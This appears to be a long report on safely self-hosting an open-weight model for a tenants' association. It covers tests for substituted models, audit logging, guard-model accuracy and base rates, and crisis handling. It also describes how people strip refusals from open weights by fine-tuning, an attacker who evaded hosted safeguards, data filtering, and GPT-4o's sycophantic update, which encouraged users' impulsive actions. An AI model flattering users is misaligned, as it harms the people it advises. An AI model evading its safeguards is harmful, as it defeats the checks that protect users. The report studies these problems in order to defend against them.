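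With 25 prompts and about ten answers to each, the test detected a median of 77.4% of altered models at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The alterations included compression and watermarks, hidden statistical patterns that identify text as machine-written.

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 services that offered Llama models, and 11 failed. They had set the false-alarm rate at 1%, so fewer than one failure would be expected by chance. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

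The test doesn't show why a service failed, and the cause may be an innocent difference in settings. A pass isn't conclusive either, since the test covers only the prompts used. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied the test to unofficial resellers of commercial models, gives the same warning. Liang also co-founded Together AI, one of the companies tested, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this connection and says that no provider saw the results before publication.

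Honest differences in settings are a serious problem for this kind of test, and a provider may replace the model for only some requests. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed a test that allows for both:

1. The tester runs each of the provider's answers through the real model and calculates how improbable its tokens are, compared with what the model would normally produce.
2. The tester finds the temperature that best explains the answers as a whole. This removes much of the effect of honest differences in settings.
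3. The tester counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too improbable.
4. If the count is higher than honest settings would normally produce, the provider fails.

The test's false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9% on 26 apparently honest services running Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma 4 31B. The researchers also simulated a provider that sent 10% of requests to another model. With 200 requests, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 setups. When the substitute for Gemma 4 31B was the cheaper Gemma 4 26B, the test caught it 89% of the time with short answers and every time with longer ones.

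But API-TAIL can fail badly when the two models are similar. When one version of Qwen3.6-27B replaced Qwen3.8-27B in 10% of requests, API-TAIL never detected the substitution with longer answers, and doubling the number of requests didn't help.

The test doesn't reliably detect compression either. Five services ran Gemma 4 31B with 4-bit weights, and audits using longer answers flagged them at rates from 2% to 53%. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) likewise found that detecting a 4-bit copy depends on the model and the questions.

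Mei and colleagues report that Model Equality Testing never detected a 10% substitution with 200 requests after they adjusted it to tolerate settings an honest provider might use. They adapted this competing method themselves, so the comparison calls for some caution.

### Checking answers with a shared seed

A tester who knows the seed can do much better. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, use the fact that most serving programs sample by adding a random number to each token's score and picking the highest total. The seed fixes those random numbers. A tester with the same weights, settings and seed can therefore predict almost every token, and in their experiments more than 98% matched exactly. Where a token differs, the tester calculates

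gap = total for the tester's token − total for the provider's token

Rounding usually causes smaller gaps than a different model does, so averaging the gaps over many tokens distinguishes the two. The method identified 4-bit copies almost perfectly within 300 tokens, with false alarms held to 1%. Detecting subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. With one larger model, the main version of the test failed to detect a slightly wrong temperature setting when honest providers used different processors.

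The provider must accept a seed and use a sampling method the tester knows. No seed is needed at temperature 0, so the association could try this test on any provider of an open model. The questions should be realistic, because a provider that recognises a test could send it to the right model.

A provider that agrees to change its software can also send a compressed record of the model's activations with each answer. Karvonen and colleagues used such records to detect 4-bit copies of a model from two tokens. But the records only show that the real model processed the text, so a dishonest provider could produce the text another way and run it through the model afterwards.

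*IMMACULATE* (2026) relies on verifiable computation, in which the provider supplies evidence that it did the calculation correctly. The method limits false alarms to 1 in 100,000, but catches as few as 1.3% of requests answered by an 8-bit copy of the model. At that rate, if a provider used such a copy for every request, about 230 checks would give a 95% chance of catching it.

| Test | What the tester needs | False alarms | What it caught |
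|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Real weights and matching settings | 5% in simulations, 1% in the 2024 audit | A median of 77.4% of altered models |
| Mei and colleagues | Real weights and a realistic range of honest settings | At most 6.9% | At least 69% of 10% substitutions, in 13 of 16 setups |
| Karvonen and colleagues | Real weights, and a shared seed or temperature 0 | 1% | Almost all 4-bit copies, within 300 tokens |
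| *IMMACULATE* | A cooperating provider | 1 in 100,000 per request | 1.3–10.3% of requests to 8-bit copies; 42–99% of requests to another model |

In principle, a zero-knowledge proof could remove the statistical uncertainty. It lets others check that a calculation is correct without seeing its private inputs. According to Karvonen and colleagues, one system needs 803 seconds to prove a single step of a 13-billion-parameter model. At that rate, proving a 2,000-token answer would take more than 18 days.

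### Attestation by secure hardware

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites earlier research that found simple comparisons of outputs unreliable, because honest servers' outputs vary too, and turned to hardware attestation instead. With attestation, the processor reports which software it is running. The server loads the program into a protected area of memory, and the processor hashes the program. The program then hashes the model file. The processor signs both hashes and a fresh random number from the user with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The random number prevents the provider from reusing an old report. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with published ones.

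The user's encrypted connection must also end inside the protected area. Otherwise the provider could show a genuine report from one machine and answer from another.

Attestation doesn't have a false-alarm rate like the statistical tests do, because a signature is either valid or not. But it requires trust in the chip manufacturer, and someone with physical access to the server might be able to extract the key. The hash of the serving program is also of little use unless outsiders can read the source code and build the same program from it.

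Nvidia's data-centre processors have supported protected computing since the H100, but the 24-gigabyte consumer cards that a small association might buy generally don't. If the association pays a provider instead, attestation is worth asking for, because the same protection can keep the provider from reading members' questions.

### An audit record for the housing-rights assistant

To repeat an answer, the volunteers need everything that could have affected it. This hypothetical record covers the question about withholding rent.

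| Field | Example entry | What it could reveal about the member |
|---|---|---|
| Model file | Apertus 1.5 8B, 4-bit copy made by the association; hash and signature | Nothing |
| Serving program | Exact vLLM build; graphics card; one question at a time; prefix caching off | Nothing |
| System prompt | Version 14, with its hash | Nothing |
| Question | Full text, with any earlier messages | Name, address, health, dispute with the landlord |
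| Documents retrieved | Heating leaflet, version 7; two passages of the statute, in order; search program version | The nature of her problem |
| Sampling | Temperature 0.3; no other limits on token choice; maximum 600 tokens; seed 48151 | Nothing |
| Output | Full answer, with any tool requests and results | Often repeats details from the question |
| Date | Day only | When she asked for help |

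Comparing hashes shows whether two people have the same model file. Hugging Face displays a hash for each large file, but anyone who took over the developer's account could replace both the file and the hash. A digital signature is stronger, because only the holder of a secret key can create it and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A correctly signed file can still be malicious, however. If the developer doesn't sign its files, the association can sign the copy it tested, which would show that the file hasn't changed since, but not where it came from.

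Apertus 1.5 needed modified serving software when it came out, so the exact build matters. The volunteers should keep a copy of that software, along with old versions of the prompt and documents, because recording a version number doesn't help if nobody can find that version.

With this record, they can investigate the advice to stop paying rent. They first repeat the question without changing anything. If the same advice comes back, they change one part at a time. If correcting the leaflet leads to the right answer, the old leaflet probably caused the error. If the answer is still wrong, they can try a different prompt or the uncompressed model.

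A landlord's lawyer might object that the volunteers could have edited the record. The association can make any later change detectable by publishing one hash each day that covers all of that day's records. Each record should include a long random number, because otherwise someone who suspected what a neighbour had asked could hash the likely wording and look for a match.

The question, documents and output need the most protection. The association can keep them in a separate encrypted file that only two volunteers can open, and delete them after 90 days unless there is a complaint. The member can keep her own copy in case of a later dispute. Removing names before storage would protect her better but change the input, so the volunteers could no longer repeat the exact answer.

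The association can let outsiders check the assistant without sharing members' questions. It can publish complete records for its lawyer's 200 test questions, which contain no personal details. Anyone with the same files and the same type of graphics card could then try to reproduce the answers.

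## Which controls of a hosted service are missing, and what can replace them?

The audit record helps the volunteers find out why the assistant gave bad advice, but only after a member has received it. Companies that run hosted services also use controls to try to prevent harm and to limit it once they notice it. The association gets none of these controls when it downloads Apertus, but it can rebuild most of them for its own members, usually in a weaker form.

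| Control | Hosted service | What the association can use instead | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity checks | Asks some users for proof of identity | Login codes for members | Checks on visitors who aren't members |
| Age checks | Estimates age from how someone uses the account | Rules suitable for teenagers, applied to everyone | Knowing who is a teenager |
| Rate limits | Caps requests per account | Web server caps questions per login code | Little, on the association's own server |
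| Filters | Classifiers check messages and answers | Guard models | The company's private rules and examples |
| Monitoring | Software and staff look for patterns across many accounts | Counts of flags; volunteers read flagged messages | Patterns that appear only across many applications |
| Bans | Company closes the account | Association cancels the login code | A ban that also covers other applications |
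| Crisis support | Specialised classifiers and responses | Fixed message with local helplines; advice desk | Trained staff at night |
| Patches | Company updates the model for everyone | Volunteers edit the prompt and install new versions | Automatic delivery |
| Rollback | Company restores an earlier version | Volunteers reload the old file | Early warning from millions of users |
| Withdrawal | Company switches the model off | Association switches its server off | Recall of everyone else's copies |
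| Incident reports | Company collects reports from all its users | Report button; public discussion on the model's page | One organisation that hears about every copy |

### Identity, age, rate limits and bans

Anthropic began asking some Claude users to verify their identity in 2026, according to a copy of its help page in Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates*. The verification request may appear when a user tries to use certain capabilities.

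The association already keeps a membership list, so its secretary can give each member a random login code. The server needs only a list of valid codes, without names. The codes keep strangers out and let the volunteers tell which questions came from the same person. This doesn't work if the association opens the assistant to the public.

Age is harder to establish. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* describes a model that uses behaviour and account details to estimate whether a ChatGPT user is under 18. Accounts flagged as under 18 get extra protections until the user proves they are an adult. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported that the system had put adults in teen mode, and that some might have to send an official ID or a selfie video to an outside company to leave it.

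In March 2026, OpenAI published an open replacement for part of this system. *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces written rules that developers can give to a filter. They cover six subjects, including graphic violence, dangerous challenges and romantic roleplay. OpenAI calls them a starting point and says they don't include all of its own safeguards. The rules also don't identify which users are teenagers, but the association could apply them to everyone, since a housing assistant has no need for romantic roleplay. The association would have to check that the rule on violence doesn't block a member who describes an assault by her landlord.

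Rate limits are easy to replace, because ordinary web server software can cap each login code at, say, 30 questions a day. A cap stops one person from using all the memory available for conversations and slows down anyone trying hundreds of jailbreaks.

Bans also depend on accounts. Anthropic (2025) reported banning 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* gives the company's figures for the second half as 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals, or about 3% of appeals. That low rate could mean the bans were mostly right or the company reviews appeals too strictly. The totals don't show how much misuse the bans prevented, since a banned user can open another account or download a model.

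The association can ban a member from the assistant by cancelling the member's code. It should decide beforehand what justifies a ban and who hears appeals. A banned member who is being evicted should still be able to reach the advice desk.

### How a guard model works

A guard model is a separate model that checks messages or answers against a policy. Its main advantage over a list of forbidden words is that it can take context into account. For example, "How do I get rid of my tenant?" could come from a landlord asking about notice periods or from someone planning violence.

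OpenAI released two open-weight guard models in October 2025, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b and the larger gpt-oss-safeguard-120b. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) contrasts them with traditional classifiers, which learn from thousands of examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe. A traditional classifier never receives the policy itself, so developers have to retrain it when the rules change. The gpt-oss-safeguard models receive the written policy along with each message, and return a verdict and their reasoning.

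In the housing assistant, it would work like this:

1. The application sends the member's message and the association's policy to the guard model.
2. The guard model writes out its reasoning and a verdict.
3. Ordinary code acts on the verdict. It can pass the message on, show a fixed reply or alert a volunteer.
4. If the message goes through, Apertus writes an answer, and the guard model checks that as well before the member sees it.

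The policy might require the guard model to flag requests for help with forging a lease or tracking down a former tenant. It should also allow members to describe threats or violence they have faced, because a filter that blocks those messages would turn away the people who most need advice. If the guard model keeps making the same mistake, the volunteers can reword the policy without retraining the model.

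Volunteers don't have to write all the code. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *gpt-oss-safeguard* describes an open library that sends the policy and text to the model and reads the verdict. The model's written reasoning can help volunteers see where a policy is unclear, but OpenAI warns that the reasoning may include rules that aren't in the policy.

Running a guard model takes extra memory and time. At about 4 bits per parameter, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard needs roughly 11 gigabytes. On the association's 24-gigabyte card, that would leave room for about four conversations of 16,000 tokens instead of nine, and the guard model would need some of that space too.

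OpenAI has the same problem on a larger scale. For subjects such as biology and self-harm, it uses small, fast classifiers to pick out relevant messages, then has a slower reasoning model review them. In some launches, this kind of reasoning took as much as 16% of total computing power. The association could copy this with a small guard model on its own card and a larger one that runs only on messages the first one flags.

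### How accurate guard models are

OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. According to OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), the larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. The ordinary gpt-oss models scored about 32%, and the internal tool on which OpenAI based the safeguard models scored 52.2%.

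Those scores understate how accurately the model applies each policy. A model that was right 85% of the time on each of five independent policies would get all five right only 44% of the time. But outsiders can't repeat the test. Hugging Face's *Toward Community-Governed Safety* (2025) welcomed the release but pointed out that the policies and examples behind OpenAI's own safety systems remain private.

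*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026) independently compared 33 filters and general-purpose models, and none of the three researchers works for a company that sells filters. The test of requests used 1,100 harmful prompts in 11 categories and 300 harmless prompts. The test of answers used 1,000 harmful question-and-answer pairs and 300 harmless pairs.

| Guard model | Harmful requests caught | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful answers caught | Self-harm requests caught |
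|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 91.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 81.0% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B | 92.7% | 0.7% | 92.8% | 79.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 86.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 64.2% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 36.0% |

The small Qwen3Guard's result is the most useful one for a volunteer group. The model caught nearly as much as the best one, yet it has only 600 million parameters and needs little more than a gigabyte of memory at 16 bits. ShieldGemma's result shows why a group shouldn't choose a filter by reputation. The ShieldGemma family appears in AI Alliance's *The state of open source trust*, a list of open safety tools, but this version missed four out of five harmful requests.

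Qwen3Guard sorts messages into safe, controversial and unsafe. The figures above come from its strict mode, which counts controversial messages as harmful. In the looser mode, the 8-billion-parameter version caught only 82.3% of harmful requests. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) also describes a version that checks an answer as the main model writes it, so the member doesn't have to wait for the whole text.

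Some guard models perform much worse outside English. *OpenGuardrails* (2025) compares them by F1, a score that combines the share of harmful content a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. On harmful answers, Llama Guard 4 scored 66.4 in English and 46.8 in Arabic, while Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B scored 78.4 and 77.2. This gives an association with Arabic-speaking members another reason to prefer Qwen3Guard.

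The false-alarm rates in the table are too low to represent real use, because Waibl and colleagues left out borderline messages. They also tested only 300 harmless prompts, so even a filter that flagged none of them could have a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%.

In other tests, false-alarm rates varied widely with the choice of messages. WildGuard, another open guard model, flagged 0.3% of the harmless requests in BELLS-O, but had an average false-alarm rate of 13.1% across the benchmarks in *Safety-Flag* (2026). In *PGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B flagged 0.4% of requests from Alpaca, a set of machine-written instructions, and 13.0% of those from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Some of the WildChat flags may have been justified, but the gap suggests that results on clean test questions are a poor guide to how often a guard model will flag what people actually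 type.

### What a flag means when harm is rare

Suppose members send 10,000 messages, of which 10 are harmful, and a filter catches 90% of harmful messages but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would catch 9 harmful messages and flag about 100 harmless ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

The general formula is

share of flags that are right = b × r / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

where b is the share of messages that are harmful, r is the share of those that the filter catches, and f is the share of harmless messages it wrongly flags.

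Reducing false alarms raises the share of correct flags far more than catching the last harmful message does. If the filter caught all 10 harmful messages, about 9% of its flags would be correct. If it still caught 9 but wrongly flagged only 0.1% of harmless messages, about 47% would be correct, as the same calculation in *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) shows.

This problem may not be visible in a published test score. Many test sets contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless messages, and about 99% of the same filter's flags would be right on such a set. *SITO* (2026) therefore recalculates a filter's results for cases where only 1%, 5% or 10% of messages are harmful.

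F1 scores can mislead in the same way. *Iris Content Guard* (2026), which introduces a guard model of that name, compared several models when each could flag at most 5% of harmless messages. Iris caught 78.6% of harmful requests and a DeepSeek model caught 46.6%, although their F1 scores were almost identical (88.8% and 88.5%).

The low share of correct flags is a bigger problem for a company than for the association. At 500 questions a month, the members would take 20 months to send 10,000 messages, so the volunteers would have five or six flags a month to read. A service with 10 million messages a day would get 109,000 flags a day and would have to automate most decisions. But if the false-alarm rate on members' questions were 13%, even the association would get about 65 flags a month, and the volunteers would probably stop reading them carefully.

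The volunteers should therefore tune the filter on their own messages. In *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026), a filter whose threshold came from one test collection flagged all 120 harmless conversations in a sample. With a threshold from another collection, it flagged none of about 1,000. The volunteers could run their own filter for a month without blocking anything, read what it flagged, and then adjust the policy or threshold.

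With so many wrong flags, the filter shouldn't ban anyone automatically. It can withhold an answer and offer the advice desk's phone number, which does little damage if the flag is wrong.

### Crisis support

A tenant facing eviction may write that she can't go on. A hosted service can handle such a message with a specialised system, such as the two-stage self-harm filter OpenAI uses to decide how ChatGPT should reply. The association has no such system, but it knows where its members live and which local services can help them.

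If the guard model detects a crisis, the application should show a message that a person wrote in advance, with the local crisis line, the emergency number and the advice desk's opening hours. This is safer than having Apertus generate the message. The application shouldn't block the conversation, because the member still needs an answer about her eviction. A false alarm only shows someone a phone number she didn't need, so the volunteers can make crisis detection much more sensitive than the rest of the filter.

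The self-harm figures in the table above don't show how well this would work, because Waibl and colleagues tested requests that promote self-harm or ask for instructions, and a member in distress may send neither. The volunteers should write their own test messages with a local counselling service, in every language their members use.

A filter can't replace a trained person who is available overnight. If the association can't provide one, it should say so in the message and give the number of a service that can.

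### Monitoring and members' privacy

Anthropic uses automated detection and user reports to find misuse, according to its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026). On its own services, it compares uploaded images with a database of known child sexual abuse material, according to an edition of its Transparency Hub. The operator of a central service can also connect requests that look harmless individually, or find the same scam across hundreds of accounts.

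Many groups host a model themselves because a provider's staff could read members' questions and governments can ask the provider for them. US agencies can ask a company to preserve a user's data for 90 days while they seek permission to see it. Anthropic reported receiving between 0 and 99 national security letters, orders and directives in 2024. That is a small number for a service of its size, but it may not reassure a tenant without secure immigration status.

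Running the guard model on the association's own server removes part of the conflict, because no message has to leave the building. The server can also check a message without keeping it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter that records its verdict, the version of the policy and the time taken, but leaves the text out of its routine statistics. The volunteers could see from such records that the number of flags had doubled in a week.

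However, they couldn't tell whether the flags were right. Someone has to read the messages to check, and in the base-rate example about 100 of every 109 flagged messages come from people who did nothing wrong. Flagged messages are also likely to be among the most private, since they mention violence, suicide or crime. To understand its filter better, the association therefore has to intrude more on members who gave it no reason to.

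The association already keeps encrypted records for 90 days in case of complaints. A reasonable compromise is to tell members that a volunteer may open a record if the filter flags it, and that nobody will open the others without a complaint. The volunteers who read flagged messages shouldn't have the list that links login codes to names. This protects members only partly, because people often mention their own names and addresses.

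Even if each group monitored its own application carefully, it would miss some of what a central service can detect. Someone who spreads a fraud across ten community applications would look like a light user of each, and the groups would have to share data to notice the fraud.

### Patches, rollback and withdrawal

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the updated model encouraged users' anger, doubts and impulsive actions.

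The rollout began on Thursday, April 24 and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and users' complaints that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and none of them had to do anything to get the old version back.

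OpenAI couldn't do this with gpt-oss, the open-weight model it released four months later. Casper and colleagues, who make this comparison, report that people were downloading gpt-oss-120b from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month. If the model had a similar fault, OpenAI could publish corrected weights and remove the old files from its page. But it couldn't alter the copies already on other people's computers, the compressed versions others had published, or the models others had built from it, and it doesn't know who has them.

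The association could still protect its own members. The volunteers could edit the system prompt within minutes, as OpenAI did, and then reload the old model file they had kept. But somebody has to follow announcements about the model and the serving program, because fixes aren't installed automatically.

Noticing a fault is the harder part. If one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, the association can expect one every two months, and the member who receives it may not complain, whereas a service with millions of users would produce thousands a day.

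Testing before release can also miss such a fault. The new model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the model anyway. The association's 200 legal questions would probably miss the problem too, so the association should add some from angry or frightened members who want the assistant to approve a bad plan, such as changing the locks on a shared flat.

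Hosted providers can also withdraw a model completely, which is useful if it proves dangerous but hard on anyone who depends on it. Good Morning America's *Anthropic halts access to powerful AI model* (2026) reported that Anthropic halted access to a powerful model in June 2026, after the US government called the company's most advanced models a security risk and barred non-US users. A tenants' association in Zurich that had built its assistant on that model would have lost access to it. If the association runs Apertus on its own server, it can decide for itself when to stop, but so can everyone else who has a copy, including people who use it to cause harm.

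### Incident reports

Reports of harmful answers from a hosted service all go to one company, which can look for a common cause. Reports about an open-weight model go to whoever runs each application, or to nobody.

The nearest open equivalent is the public discussion page that accompanies each model on Hugging Face. The company's *Reports on the Hub* (2024) describes how people use these pages to report problems, discuss them with the uploader, and sometimes resolve them. Anyone considering the model can read the discussion, but people who have already downloaded it may never see the warning. The uploader may also be a volunteer who only compressed the file.

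The assistant should have a report button beside every answer. The volunteers can use the audit record to find the cause of a reported error, and should tell the model's developer if the weights seem to be at fault. They could also publish a short description of the error with the model version, the type of question and the correction, but without the member's words. If publishing the error would help an attacker, they should report it privately first. These steps are worth taking even if the law doesn't require them.

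### Anyone who copies the code can remove the filter

The association publishes its code so that other groups can use and check it. Anyone who downloads the code and Apertus has a working housing assistant and can delete the few lines that call the guard model. Casper and colleagues call external safeguards on open-weight models trivial to disable. Login codes, rate limits, logs and crisis messages are just as easy to remove because they are also ordinary code around the model.

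Only safeguards trained into the weights would be copied with the model, and those may not last. Keeping the filter's code secret wouldn't help, because the copier can run the model without it. Requiring every copy to contact a guard model on a central server wouldn't help either, because the copier could remove that step.

The association's filter therefore protects people who use the association's server. It can stop Apertus from giving a member dangerous advice and stop a member from using the server to write threats to a neighbour, but a determined abuser can run the model elsewhere.

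The filter is still worth publishing, because most people who copy a housing assistant want to help tenants. A group in another city would get a working policy, test messages and crisis procedure that it might never have written itself. ROOST's *Safety Tooling needs Open Tech* argues that small developers often lack the resources to build safety tools and sometimes can't access existing ones. ROOST is a non-profit that OpenAI, Google, Discord and Roblox founded in 2025 with $27 million. It plans to offer moderation consoles, policy templates and test datasets to smaller platforms, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*.

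It is unclear how many projects use such tools. A stored copy of the model page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* shows 5,595 downloads in the previous month, a tiny fraction of the figure for gpt-oss-120b. This count isn't a fair measure of how many applications have a filter, since the smaller version is easier to run and many other guard models exist. But it is not evidence that people who download a model usually download a guard model with it.

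### Hosted controls also fail

Supporters of open models can reply that the controls they give up don't work very well. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, an article on the legal and security site Lawfare, Uren (2026) describes an attacker who used two hosted models in more than 1,000 sessions and received only ten policy warnings. Uren argues that the case doesn't prove safeguards useless. Criminals and legitimate security testers often make the same requests, and the text of a request may not show who is asking.

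The same difficulty would affect the association's guard model. A request for a former tenant's new address could come from a neighbour who has her post or from a violent ex-partner. A bigger model or a stricter policy can't determine which, but a volunteer who phones the member might find out.

Hosted services also restrict people they shouldn't, as when ChatGPT mistakenly placed adults in its teen mode. Central control can spread a mistake as quickly as it corrects one. OpenAI's faulty update reached ChatGPT's users in about a day.

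The reply is strongest for requests that look like ordinary work, where a hosted filter may add little. It is weaker for requests that are suspicious in themselves, such as the sensitive biology questions that GLM-5.2 answered more often than the filtered American models in CAISI's tests. A provider that misses an attacker at first can also close the account later and give investigators its records. With downloaded weights, there is no account to close, and the only records are on the attacker's own computer.

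## Can safety be built into the weights so that it lasts?

Someone who copies the housing assistant can delete its guard model in a minute, but the copy of Apertus will still behave as its developers trained it to. Developers can't yet make that training permanent, so people who have a copy can remove it too. The most durable method so far is to keep dangerous material out of the training data, but it works much better for some subjects than for others.

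### Refusing to answer and not knowing the answer

Developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests late in training, after it has learned from a huge amount of text. This changes what the model does with its knowledge but leaves most of it in place. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier research that describes the effect of fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

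Anyone who holds the weights can therefore remove the refusals cheaply, and Casper and colleagues report that people have already done so with thousands of text models. Researchers have tried to make late-stage safeguards harder to remove, and they often report that a new safeguard survives hostile training on thousands of examples. But when other teams attack these safeguards, even the best last only several hundred updates to the weights. The safeguards that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

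A model that never learned a subject is harder to misuse than one trained to refuse requests about it. Refusal training leaves the knowledge in the model, where an attacker can uncover it. If the model lacks the knowledge, the attacker has to find suitable text and teach the model the subject.

### The Deep Ignorance experiment

In August 2025, O'Brien and colleagues from EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford tested this idea on knowledge related to biological weapons. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of either ordinary or filtered data.

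Their filter had two stages:

1. A program searched every document for terms on a blocklist, which Llama 3.3 70B had compiled from about 24,000 scientific documents. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92% of the total, went straight into the training data.
2. A small classifier read the remaining documents and decided which ones were really about the unwanted subject. The researchers had trained it on about 198,000 examples, including ordinary biology papers, so that it wouldn't reject every text that mentioned a pathogen.

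The classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and removed every pre-training document the blocklist caught. These made up 8.4% of the total, and many were harmless.

To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used a multiple-choice test of facts that are harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. The test was flawed because always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, while random guessing among four options would score 25%. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model rated each answer without being shown the others, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers found no loss on tests of reading, common sense and general knowledge outside biology.

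The researchers then trained the filtered models on the missing subject. After 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, the models still had little knowledge of it. They withstood more than ten times as much hostile training as models with safeguards added late in training.

For a community project, the more important result is that further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly disabled the late-stage safeguards. The filtered models still lacked knowledge of the dangerous subject after the same training. A group that fine-tunes a model on housing law could disable a late-stage safeguard by accident, and wouldn't know unless it tested for this.

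The filtered models' resistance is less impressive when measured in money rather than training steps. The hostile training took 17 hours on two processors. At the $2.40 per processor-hour that Public AI planned for, that would cost about $80, and an attacker could afford to train for longer. The 300 million tokens used were equal to about 0.06% of each model's original training data. Casper and colleagues, who include O'Brien, concede that thousands of steps may cost only tens of dollars, and that it is unclear how hard it would be for an attacker to find suitable text.

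The 10,000-step figure also comes from the method's inventors, and outsiders have often broken safeguards much sooner than their inventors did. It is also unclear how well the method works in larger models. The first Apertus models trained on more than 25 times as much text as the tested models, and Casper and colleagues don't know whether larger models need stricter filtering.

O'Brien and colleagues also added false information about the subject to the training data, hoping to make the models even harder to teach. Instead, this often raised the models' scores on the test. The researchers suspect that even false biology texts made the models familiar enough with the field to guess better.

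### Supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt

Filtering fails when someone gives the model the information it lacks. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the summaries of biology papers, then put the relevant summary in the prompt with each question. Both filtered and unfiltered models could then answer well.

The housing assistant gets its legal knowledge this way too. Someone who copied the association's code could replace the leaflets with other documents, and a filtered model would use those just as readily.

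O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right documents can read them without a model's help. That is a fair point about a single clear paper, but a weaker one when a novice needs help finding twenty papers and working out how they fit together. Human experts search their field better than beginners, and the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would be less useful to an attacker even with a search tool. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

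Combining filtering with a late-stage safeguard that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous topics gave better results. Models with both protections resisted answering even when the answer was in the prompt. But none of the models withstood an attacker who both trained them further and supplied the documents.

### Where filtering does less

OpenAI's researchers also tried data filtering on gpt-oss, and Casper and colleagues report that it was ineffective. Developers rarely publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used for filtering, so it is hard to tell why the result differs from that of *Deep Ignorance*. One possible reason is that OpenAI's biology experiments let the model browse the web, where it could look up what it hadn't learned.

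Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best when a developer removes a whole field of science or engineering. It is less effective for narrow scientific topics and for tendencies such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests. A filter must also work in every language in the training data, as the chemical-weapons terms in Apertus's non-English text showed.

Computer security may be the hardest case, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge. A volunteer repairing a flaw in the housing assistant's login page has to understand how someone could exploit it. A model without this knowledge would be safer in an attacker's hands, but it would also be less useful to the people maintaining the server. It is still unclear whether filtering can separate the two uses.

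Pre-training filters may also be limited because models can learn dangerous skills later in training. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3, which it announced in August 2026, to find security flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The model's ability to exploit flaws then grew more than the company had intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Because the model learned these skills after pre-training, removing hacking manuals from the original data might have made little difference.

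Even so, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) calls data filtering currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a released model. More than 100 people from AI companies, governments, universities and civil society contributed to the document. The judgement seems right for biology, but it only ranks filtering against other safeguards that are very easy to remove. The document also recommends preparing society for misuse, because prevention can't be relied on once weights are public.

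### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

If people can remove a model's refusals, testing only the version with refusals doesn't show what the model could help them do. Before release, a developer can instead alter the model to be as dangerous as possible and test that version. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss and described it in *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published on August 5, 2025.

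The researchers tried to draw out as much of the model's ability in biology and hacking as they could. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text.

They then compared the altered model with closed and open-weight models. It did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had rated below "High" capability on its own scale in both areas. gpt-oss might have added slightly to what open-weight models could already do in biology, but it didn't substantially advance their capabilities. OpenAI says these results contributed to its decision to release the weights.

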